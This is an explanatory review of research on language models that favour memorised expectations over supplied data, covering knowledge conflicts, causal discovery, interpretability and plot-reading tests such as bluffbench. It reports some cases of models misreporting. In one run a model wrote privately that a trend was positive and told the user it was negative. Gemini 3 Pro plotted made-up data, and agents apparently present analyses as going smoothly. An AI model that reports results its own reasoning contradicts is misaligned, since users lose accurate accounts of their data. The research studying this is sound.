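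The models saw the first five numbers of a series and had to explain its pattern in one sentence. Some series added or multiplied by a constant, some followed a rule except for one number that was off by 1, and 100 were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. For a random series, Ishikawa and colleagues accepted either a statement that it was random or any rule that fitted the numbers. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers.

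All five models correctly explained every series with a constant difference. The table shows how often they gave an acceptable answer for the random series, first with the original prompt and then with one that allowed "random" as an answer.

| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 31% | 30% |
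| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

With the original prompt, the models asserted a false pattern in 48 to 100% of the random series, with suggestions that included atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone codes. The prompt asked them to explain "the regularity", which implies that there is one. Four of the five models improved greatly once the prompt stopped implying this, so pressure to give a definite answer accounts for most of their errors, though not for Gemini's. Results for o3 also support this explanation. When it graded its own answers for the random series, it accepted only 52 out of 100, so it could often tell that a rule didn't fit after stating it.

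Some models did worse on series that almost followed a familiar rule than on random numbers. In one set of series, the steps grew steadily except for one altered number. Even with the option to answer "random", GPT-4.1 gave an acceptable answer for only 9% of these series, compared with 84% for o3. The exception is easy to overlook because the familiar rule fits most of the series. Real datasets often contain a familiar pattern with exceptions, so this result may matter more in practice than the one for random numbers.

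The newest of these models date from April 2025. Those that reasoned before answering did better than the rest, so current models may well make fewer of these errors. Ishikawa and colleagues also gave the models no tools, and a few lines of code would have exposed most of the false rules.

### Causes inferred from variable names

Causal discovery is the task of working out which variables in a dataset affect which others. The result is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Data alone often can't determine it. For two correlated variables,

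$$P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

so "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the observations equally well unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Some prior knowledge is therefore legitimate here, and language models have plenty. They can draw an arrow from "smoking" to "lung cancer" without seeing a single patient.

Early reports that models outperformed statistical methods at this task relied on a public collection of graphs called bnlearn. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs. Given a graph's name and its list of variables, the model drew every arrow correctly in the three smallest graphs, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. On three larger graphs, it scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when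 a model adds false arrows or misses true ones.

Common sense could explain some of those arrows. It is less likely to explain how the model correctly listed all the variables (37 for Alarm) when given only the name "Alarm" or "Child".

A method that relies only on a language model scored 0.93 on the Asia graph but 0.54 on an Alzheimer's graph that experts published after the models' training data ended. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Alzheimer's graph is also a harder problem, since the experts who drew it disagreed about many of its arrows.

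Three papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether models are recalling memorised graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* reports that gpt-5-nano recited the Asia graph almost perfectly, but got only two of 15 arrows right in a second graph and none in a third. *DMCD* found no sign that its model was recalling benchmark graphs. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, disguising the variable names made many graphs much harder to identify, yet combining a model with a statistical method helped no more on easily identified graphs than on others. These checks suggest that memorisation is serious for a few famous small graphs and much weaker elsewhere.

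Even when a model has not memorised a dataset, the knowledge it draws from names has limits. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that a model working alone caught most of the true arrows in several public graphs but added too many false ones. *CauScientist* (2026) reported that Qwen3-32B made about 62 errors by itself on the Alarm graph, while a method that used only the data made about 19.

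Adding observations to the prompt sometimes helps. In *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, Susanti and Färber (2025) gave GPT-4 the variable names with and without 100 rows of data. With their better prompting method, the rows raised F1 from 0.85 to 0.90 on Asia, from 0.66 to 0.77 on Cancer, and from 0.50 to 0.54 on a graph about transport use. The results were less encouraging in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, where Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 graphs. Adding data raised GPT-4o's F1 on five of them and lowered it on nine. GPT-3.5 failed to produce a usable result on 11 of the 14 once the prompt included data.

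In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, little but the numbers: 100 rows of values for three artificial variables. The models had to say which variables were correlated. They did slightly better when the values had only one or two significant digits. With more digits, their F1 fell to about 0.5, which Wu and colleagues consider equivalent to guessing. If GPT-4 was equally poor at reading correlations from raw rows, most of its 0.90 on Asia came from the variable names. Susanti and Färber never replaced those names with codes, so we can't tell from their results how much GPT-4 learned from the rows.

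## Text that contradicts the model's memory, and what happens inside the network

In most of the experiments with column names, the names and the values supported the same answer, so it was hard to tell how much each contributed. Knowledge conflicts avoid this problem because the text contradicts the model's memory. Researchers have mostly studied them with short factual questions, because it is easy to find out what a model would answer without the text, and one sentence is enough to contradict that answer.

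The experimenter asks a question without any context and records the answer, then supplies a passage that supports a different answer and asks again. If the model repeats its first answer, it has gone by its memory. It doesn't matter whether that answer was true. Many studies summarise the results as a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ is the number of answers that match the model's memory and $f_c$ the number that match the passage. Answers that match neither drop out. A model that gives 10 answers from memory, 10 from the passage and 80 others would therefore have a ratio of 50%.

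### Why the early results disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by replacing one name with another in the passages they gave to models. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers that it fought Germany. The researchers used versions of Google's T5 that they had trained to answer questions from passages. On questions the models had answered correctly before the swap, they kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on the Natural Questions dataset and up to 75% after training on NewsQA. The memorisation ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions.

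How much these models relied on memory depended on the question. After training on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% for the training questions, 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% for new questions with unfamiliar answers. Most of the errors therefore involved answers that the models had just been trained to give. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory, presumably because the passages had so often been useless. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data cut the ratio for the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

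Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reported nearly the opposite. (This is a different Xie from the one who proposed the Bayesian account of in-context learning.) They had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting the false answer, and used a separate model to check that the passage supported it. To keep only firm answers, they also showed each model its own earlier explanation and dropped the question if the model's answer changed. When every passage in the prompt contradicted the model's answer, the eight models had memorisation ratios of 1.7 to 15.8% on questions about people, places and creative works. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, most ratios were below 20%, but two versions of the Vicuna model reached 32.1% and 44.9%.

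Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises the disagreement by saying that models answered from memory 47% of the time in the first study and from the passage 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on the simpler questions. The 47% does not appear in the 2021 paper, whose results vary too much between datasets and model sizes for one number to represent them.

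The way the passages were written explains part of the gap. When Xie and colleagues swapped names in existing passages instead of writing new ones, the same models often kept their original answers. One swapped passage called London the capital of the USA, then mentioned the Washington Monument. That detail is evidence against the passage's claim, and a careful reader would doubt it too. But the T5 models' training must also have mattered, since human graders found most of the 2021 passages fluent and could usually pick out the new answer.

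### Passages on both sides

A model that follows a single passage contradicting its memory may still answer from memory when another passage supports that memory. Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side. The table shows the memorisation ratios.

| Passages for the memory | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
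| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label is debatable, because under Bayes' rule two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so the answer should depend on the prior. By that standard, ChatGPT's 43% means it relies too little on its prior, if anything.

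Other results are harder to justify. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second. The models also accepted a familiar answer with much less support. When the researchers replaced the contradicting passage with its bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A prior could produce some of this asymmetry, since an unexpected claim needs more evidence than an expected one.

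### What the task asks for

Whether a model should follow a passage depends on what the user wants. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed the task. For each question that a model answered consistently, they prepared a passage that agreed with that answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If the model's answer was that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

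Contradictions reduced performance only slightly when the model just had to copy the relevant sentence, but much more when it had to understand the passage and answer from it alone. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its prior knowledge, even though the instructions were to ignore that knowledge.

GPT-5.2 had the reverse problem when it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The same model relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in the other, so a single score for its reliance on memory would be misleading.

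Sun and colleagues also tried to make the models follow the passage more closely. Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model helped on the passage-only task, but repeating the passage worked about as well or better. When the model was supposed to answer from memory, the explanations hurt performance more than repetition did.

A model that grades answers should also go only by what it is given. A grader built on GPT-4o compared free-text answers with an answer key. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. For a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home, the answer in the key was yes. The graded answer was also yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was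 dangerous. A language model that grades data analyses could similarly reject a finding that is surprising but correct for the file.

### Three situations, five recent models

Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees only a document that contradicts its memory, and its response depends on the document's quality. In the second, its own answer is also an option, and its choice depends on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use, and they mostly determine which one it uses.

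The experiment used 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each paired with one false sentence. In the second situation, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer as a previous turn of the conversation, followed by a statement that a new source disagreed. The third situation used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
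|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither the document's answer nor the model's own, so the replies outside its 53.4% did not all give the model's own answer.

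Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. Across the five models, the odds of switching fell by 31 to 40% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's monthly Wikipedia views. This is roughly how a prior should behave if popular facts appear more often in the training data and models therefore learn them more strongly. The trend was weakest for Gemini, and disappeared under some ways of counting unclear replies.

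Presenting the earlier answer as the model's own turn made a difference. When the prompt only told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, the model still followed the document 98.2% of the time. So the second situation may partly measure a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier statement, rather than how well the model knows a fact.

The proposal helps sort the older studies, but its account of the first situation is incomplete. Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences with no supporting detail, and most models accepted them almost every time, so a lone claim evidently doesn't need to be elaborate or persuasive. Models may accept one as long as nothing around it gives them a reason to doubt it, as the Washington Monument did. The experiment can't settle whether this explanation is right, because it didn't vary the quality of the documents.

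GPT-5.5's results also look inconsistent with GPT-5.2's in *Task Matters*. GPT-5.5 was hardly ever misled when told to use its own knowledge, while GPT-5.2 usually was when the contradiction was plausible. The test materials probably explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one defensible answer and passages from real sources, whereas Jeripity Venkata used invented claims and warned the models that the document might contain errors.

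Augenstein's group found that facts that change over time were harder to update through the context than facts that never change, even though changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as the measure of change, but the questions were mostly about settled facts, such as a film's director, for which edit counts are a poor sign of whether the fact has changed. Augenstein's group also compared artificial conflicts with documents that a real search would return. Conflicts were rare in the real documents, and models' answers departed from the context less often than artificial tests suggest.

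### Wording, size and training

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how much such results depend on the model and the prompt. They ran 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 47,299 prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They also tested five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company.

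Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, which may be because they had memorised more of the facts. When the prompt contained no contradiction, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. A small model that repeats a false claim about a book's author may never have learned who wrote the book. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the label-flipping experiments, where larger models were better at following the examples.

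The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. With the standard question, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. The change is understandable, because "Of course" suggests that common knowledge should come next, but it means that testing with a single prompt can make the same model appear to follow the text always or almost never.

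Further training had no consistent effect either. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the use of memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral's Ministral 3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so these figures may not apply to ordinary conversations.

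All 31 models followed the context more when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, with a median increase of 19 points. Repetition also had a strong effect on the Pythia models, which gave the false capital 85 to 97% of the time when the context stated it twice.

### Looking inside the network

These experiments show which source won but not how. Researchers who study the inside of a model use a few standard ideas.

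The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and the final version determines the next token. An attention head is a small component of a layer that copies information from some positions in the text to others. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. Steering means changing these internal values while the model runs, to push its output in a chosen direction.

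*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two attention heads that help a model name a country's capital. Both carry the country's name to the position where the answer will appear. One also does part of the recall, because its weights alone map the names of some countries to their capitals. The other is active in many tasks, including ones that depend entirely on the context, and seems to amplify whichever answer is already ahead.

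Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where the two answers to their capital questions separate. At each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{capital in the prompt}) - \log P_\ell(\text{memorised capital})$$

A positive value means the prompt's answer is ahead. In every model family, a clear gap opened only in the second half of the network. The choice may begin earlier, because the logit lens detects information only once it is in a form that the model's output step can use.

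### Heads that favour memory or context

The capital questions come from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). To find individual attention heads that determine which of the two answers the model gives, they translated each head's output into the model's vocabulary and checked whether it raised the score of the memorised city or the one in the prompt. Some heads consistently favoured one of the two.

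Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, distinguished "memory heads", which retrieve what the model learned in training, from "context heads", which retrieve information from the prompt. They located the conflict in the later layers, where information from both kinds of head comes together. By switching off selected heads, they increased the models' use of memory by 44.0% or their use of the context by 38.5%. This is better evidence than observing the heads, because it shows that they affect the answer.

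Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads don't have exclusive roles. The same component can carry both contextual and memorised information, which they call superposition. Fouilhé and colleagues, who reused their data, also describe how a head that favours the context can start to favour memory after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The effects of changing several heads don't simply add up either. Developers therefore can't just turn down a fixed set of memory heads whenever a user supplies a dataset.

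Li, Chen and Tong therefore designed a steering method, JuICE, that runs the model twice to reduce the effects of this mixing. It can push a model towards either its memory or its context without retraining, though someone still has to choose which. It outperformed earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures. Augenstein reports that when her group compared many techniques for making models use their context, from simple prompts to changes inside the network, none was best overall.

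### A right answer that loses to a likelier one

A model that gives the expected answer instead of the correct one may have failed to work out the correct answer, or may have worked it out and then written something else. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, argue that the second is sometimes true. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 three tasks that each have one correct answer and require no world knowledge: counting identical letters, decoding words in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, and forming a word from the initials of other words.

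The model did much better when the answer was a common word or number. When counting, it was accurate for lengths that are multiples of ten and scored zero on most others. In one decoding problem, it correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l one at a time, then gave the word as "infield". The error came in the last step, where the model replaced "infidel" with a more likely word even though the correct letters were already in the context.

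The simplest remedy the researchers tried was an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge. They also tried fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, of either the whole model or its best single layer.

| Version | Counting | Decoding | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
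| Fine-tuned, one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction gave the model no information about the answers, so the gains in counting and initials are good evidence that the model could already solve many of these problems. The instruction had little effect on decoding.

The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues kept the test answers out of the training examples, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But a model could still have learned a better procedure from several thousand examples, such as how to join initials, and applied it to new words. The researchers counter that fine-tuning helped much less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where the prior should hardly matter. That comparison is only suggestive, since multiplying three-digit numbers may be harder to learn.

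They also used the logit lens to look for the prior itself. For the decoding task, they asked the model to guess the answer before it saw the encoded word, much like a no-data baseline. They then compared the ranking of candidate words in that guess with the ranking at each layer when the model had the real problem. In most layers, the two rankings were related on either nearly every question or none, so the prior seems to be concentrated in certain layers.

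Attempts to read out the correct answer or remove the prior by simple means failed. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal values, scored close to 0% on answers it had not been trained on. Earlier research had linked a direction in these values to the choice between context and prior, but steering along it lowered accuracy to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on initials. Removing a direction linked to word frequency gave an accuracy of 19.8% on counting but only 6.7% on initials. A direction that controls which capital a model names may therefore have little to do with other kinds of prior.

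### Outdated code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied programs written by models rather than one-word answers. They asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write a program and noted which functions it used. They then repeated the request, adding that one of those functions was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. Some prompts also named a replacement.

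All three models kept using the old function in the large majority of cases. The two larger models followed the new information more often than the smallest did, whereas on factual questions larger models had relied more on memory. Naming a replacement made programs that followed the new information less likely to be correct, and the 8-billion-parameter model often used both the old function and the new one.

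The notices were invented, and the models were least likely to follow the ones that were hard to believe, such as the deprecation of a basic Python operator. A deprecated function also usually still works, so a model that uses one hasn't necessarily ignored the notice. But a programmer who receives such a notice would normally act on it and expect an assistant to do the same.

Bae and colleagues then trained probes to detect from the residual stream whether an answer would follow memory or the prompt. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. When trained on factual questions and tested on code, they were close to 50% accurate in most layers, no better than guessing, but reached 80.65% in the later-middle layers of the largest model. Picking the best result from many layers tends to overstate accuracy, though several neighbouring layers showed the same effect. Steering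 improved the rate of getting the intended kind of answer by up to 12.6% over a random baseline, and its success depended on the model, the task and the steering direction.

A model may therefore have an internal signal of conflict that is common to questions and code, but the signal isn't yet reliable enough to warn a user that an analysis has ignored the data.

### From one sentence to many rows

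In all these conflicts, the prompt contains a statement that contradicts the model's memory, but a dataset usually contains no such statement. In the edited sleep table, one row shows that a student who slept five hours scored 82, which doesn't contradict the belief that long sleepers do better. The contradiction appears only after someone compares the averages of the two groups. A model that never computes those averages has no conflict to resolve, and may report the familiar pattern without any sign of having rejected the data.

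Xie and colleagues tested a case closer to a dataset. They split the facts supporting ChatGPT's preferred answer into separate pieces of evidence and left the evidence for the other answer in one passage. ChatGPT switched to the other answer in 38.2% of cases. Splitting up evidence can therefore lead a model to favor an intact passage for another answer, even when the content of the split evidence is unchanged. The evidence in a dataset is also split up, since it is spread over every row.

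The surrounding text can also weaken a contradiction's effect. Fouilhé and colleagues took a prompt containing a false claim and added about 512 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals, which resemble the other rows of a table. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the false claim 29.6% of the time when it came before these statements and 7.8% of the time when it was in the middle of them. Pythia is a small, old model, so these percentages won't apply to current models, but Augenstein also reports that models are less faithful to long contexts.

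The high rates at which recent models accept a lone document therefore apply only to the last step of an analysis, when the result has already been written as a sentence. In an earlier experiment, models that read a false total likewise based their decisions on it almost every time. If a program computes the averages and prints that short sleepers scored 80 and long sleepers 67, a current model will probably report that result. Its prior has more influence when the model has to find the pattern in the rows itself.

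Some of the other findings probably apply to datasets too. Models should fall back on prior knowledge most on familiar subjects, as they did with popular facts. A model that has written down what it expects to find may be less likely to accept a contrary result, since Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document less often after giving their own answers. The wording of the request should also matter, because asking what is true, rather than what the file shows, invites background knowledge. A model that counts rows without code may drift towards round numbers, as Llama 3 did when counting letters.

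The findings about attention heads are much less certain to apply to datasets. These studies identified memory and context heads using short factual prompts, not tables. If changing a single sentence can change a head's role, different heads may matter when a model reads 4,000 survey answers than when it names a capital city.

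## Charts that show the opposite of what is expected

When a model is given a chart, a program has already done the calculations that a table of rows would leave to the model. But the pattern isn't stated in words, as it would be in a written result, so the model has to read it from the picture. A model with a strong expectation may describe the pattern it expected instead of the one shown.

Couch and Altman (2026) discovered this by accident. They work at Posit, which makes data analysis software, including AI agents that write and run code. In a talk called *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, they recall checking whether one of these agents could see the plots it made. They asked it to plot horsepower against miles per gallon in mtcars, a table of car models built into the programming language R. The plot normally slopes downwards because powerful cars burn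 more fuel, and thousands of online examples use this table, so an agent could describe the plot without looking. They therefore secretly reversed the horsepower values, but the agent still reported a strong negative association.

They assumed that the image wasn't reaching the model and kept changing how they sent it. Then they had the agent run code that drew between three and ten points in a random colour. The agent correctly reported three cyan points, so it could see its plots.

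### Famous data, suggestive names and neutral names

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes bluffbench, a test based on the accident. A model writes code for a plot, receives the image and describes it. The table shows the test's three conditions, with first-round scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | What the model plots | Example | First-round accuracy |
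|---|---|---|---|
| Altered famous data | A well-known dataset, secretly changed | Horsepower and fuel economy | about 10% |
| Suggestive names | Invented data whose names suggest a pattern that isn't there | Study hours and exam scores | 50–65% |
| Neutral names | Invented data with columns called x and y | A rising, falling or curved trend | 67–85% |

The horsepower edit subtracts each car's value from the highest value in the table:

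$$\text{new horsepower} = \text{highest horsepower} - \text{true horsepower}$$

This reverses the direction of every trend involving horsepower but not its strength. In the replies that Couch and Altman quote, all three models described the usual negative relationship.

The study-hours data are subtler. The code on Posit's *bluffbench* homepage simulates 75 students who study between 2 and 35 hours a week. They score about 62 regardless of their hours, except that those who study 20 to 25 hours get 28 extra points. The plot shows a flat band of points with one sudden jump.

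Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the high scorers but added that students who studied more scored slightly better on average. That may have been true, since the raised section lies a little to the right of the middle and the code therefore implies a correlation of about 0.16. But the plot shows a flat line with a strange jump, and the answer describes it as the familiar link between hard work and better scores. Answers like this are harder to grade than answers about horsepower. According to the *bluffbench* documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers using a written description of what each plot shows.

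### Why poor eyesight was not the cause

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (January 2026), Altman and Couch tested whether the models were just bad at reading plots. On the neutral charts, GPT-5.2 was right 100% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The results were similar or better when the models were given only the image and didn't have to write the code (97%, 100% and 87%, in the same order). But when Altman and Couch altered a famous table of diamonds so that larger stones cost less, none of the models ever reported that the price fell with size.

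This is convincing for the diamonds and the cars, because rising and falling trends are among the simplest patterns a plot can show, and the neutral charts included both. It is less convincing for the study hours, because the neutral charts showed straightforward relationships, and a jump in one narrow range is harder to describe whatever the columns are called. A cleaner comparison would plot the same 75 points twice, once labelled "study hours" and "exam score" and once labelled "x" and "y".

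Altman and Couch later replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in their published results, but the newer model often plotted made-up data instead of the data supplied. They don't consider its scores a fair measure of its ability.

### Four attempted fixes

Telling models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge had made little difference. Altman and Couch then tried to make Claude Opus 4.5 describe the plots correctly.

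One fix had the model write itself a memo about only the visual elements, as though it knew nothing about the subject, before giving its interpretation. This raised accuracy to 92% on the data with suggestive names. It had no effect on the altered famous data, where no other fix raised accuracy above roughly 10% either. In one run, the model wrote in its private notes that the association was, oddly, positive, and then told the user it was negative. Llama 3's "infield" was a similar error.

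Extended thinking, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, also helped with the suggestive names. But Altman and Couch used it together with the memo, so the result doesn't show the effect of thinking alone.

Next, the researchers showed the plot to a second copy of the model that couldn't see the conversation, and gave the main model the copy's description instead of the plot. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. In one log, the copy correctly described falling diamond prices, but the main model reported rising ones.

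Finally, they wrote the opening of the main model's reply, including the correct description, and let the model continue. It typically contradicted that opening. Scores rose, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text.

The last two results, in which a model rejected a true description, are hard to reconcile with the experiments on knowledge conflicts, in which recent models accepted a single false sentence almost every time. The fame of the datasets may explain this, since models were also less likely to give up well-known facts. The descriptions may also have been unpersuasive, because the second copy was told to ignore the axis labels and so described a pattern without naming the variables. Either way, describing a result in words doesn't guarantee that a model will report it.

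In the label-flipping experiments, models had some reason to treat contradictory examples as mistakes. They had less reason to do so here, because they were prompted to describe what they saw. Yet they reported the familiar trend as though it were visible in the plot. An analyst who knows mtcars well should suspect an error in the file, and Altman and Couch want models to raise such doubts.

### From 9% to 73%

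Newer models improved results more than any of the fixes did. Couch and Altman list each model that set a new record on the altered versions of famous datasets.

| Model | Released | Accuracy on altered famous data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
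| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Fable 5's score probably understates its ability. When a request looked related to biology, Anthropic's safety filters sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in nearly all the cases that Fable 5 got wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations also couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them.

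The samples are small. The original test used 11 altered famous datasets and ran each three times. If later rounds did the same, 73% is 24 correct answers out of 33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 67% is 22. A difference of two answers is weak evidence that one model is better, especially as three runs on one dataset aren't independent. The rise from 3 correct answers to 24, however, is far too large to be chance.

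A more serious worry is that newer models may have been trained on Bluffbench and the posts about it, which have been public since 2025. A model trained on text about tampered copies of mtcars has a new prior, that mtcars may be tampered with, and could answer correctly without having become any better at reading plots. Unaltered famous datasets would help detect this, but none of the three conditions includes any.

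Couch and Altman also suppose, without testing it, that any human data scientist would score close to 100% on all three conditions. An expert would probably find gross reversals like the one in mtcars easy to spot, but *Contextualization or Rationalization* (2026) found that people's beliefs about causes also affected how they interpreted data visualisations.

The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it makes the kind of agent the posts recommend, one that pauses often and shows its code. The posts also report that the company's product, Posit Assistant, did better than the basic test setup with every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 on data with suggestive names. The instructions that may account for this advantage aren't open source, although users can ask the agent to reveal them. The main finding is easier to check, because the code and transcripts for the original test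 are public.

### Subtle flaws in longer sessions

In June 2026, Couch and Altman warned that bluffbench was simpler than real use. The model gets one short request and one tool, whereas a real agent may draw a plot hundreds of turns into a conversation full of irrelevant messages. They reported that even the best models still struggled to notice surprising patterns in such sessions.

A month later, Posit revised that view in its account of a successor test, bluffbench2. The developers first moved the old trick into longer, more realistic sessions and found that it generally no longer fooled current models. This also eased their worry that the models were merely recognising the original setup from training.

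Posit also ran the reverse test, telling models to transform the data and then secretly changing the result so that the plot showed the original relationship. The models reliably noted that the data looked unchanged, whereas a model that relied on its expectations would have reported the effect of its transformation. This result also counts against the idea that the models had only learned to expect tampering with famous datasets. Posit gives no figures for these trials, so they are weaker evidence than the scores. They also concern only plots, and some research agents still keep an answer after experimenters reverse the data behind it.

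Bluffbench2 therefore tests whether an agent mentions subtle flaws that could occur in real data, such as readings from a stuck sensor, mixed units or two swapped columns. After a few routine requests, the agent draws a plot containing such a flaw. In one example, most points in a plot of patients' cholesterol look normal, but a few lie exactly on a straight line because one study site had filled in missing values with estimates. The agent earns a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after the user asks what is in the plot.

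The top score was 16%, shared by Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Posit attributes the low scores mainly to limited vision, because models consistently pointed out the same kinds of flaw when the developers made them more obvious. The scoring supports this explanation. Even if all of the 16% came from half points, each of the top models failed to mention the flaw in at least 68% of cases, even when asked about the plot. A model that had seen the flaws and chosen not to mention them would have earned more half points.

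The agents' habits may still have contributed. They sometimes added a trend line nobody had requested, and were then much less likely to notice the flaw. Posit also suspects that the agents tend to act as though the analysis is going smoothly. But a score of 16% on faint irregularities isn't evidence that models replaced the data with prior knowledge.

### Charts redrawn with new data

A much larger experiment separates answers that ignore a change to a chart from answers that misread the change. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Chartographer*, 2026) took 440 questions about published charts and had a model write code to reproduce each chart. They changed the underlying data and drew ten new versions, keeping the question the same wherever possible, and used a program to calculate the new answers.

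They tested 15 models. The table shows the average for nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covers only questions that a model had answered correctly for the original chart. ChartQA contains mostly conventional charts, CharXiv contains scientific figures, and ChartMuseum contains more varied designs.

| Source of the charts | Correct new answer | Wrong, repeating the old answer | Wrong in some other way |
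|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

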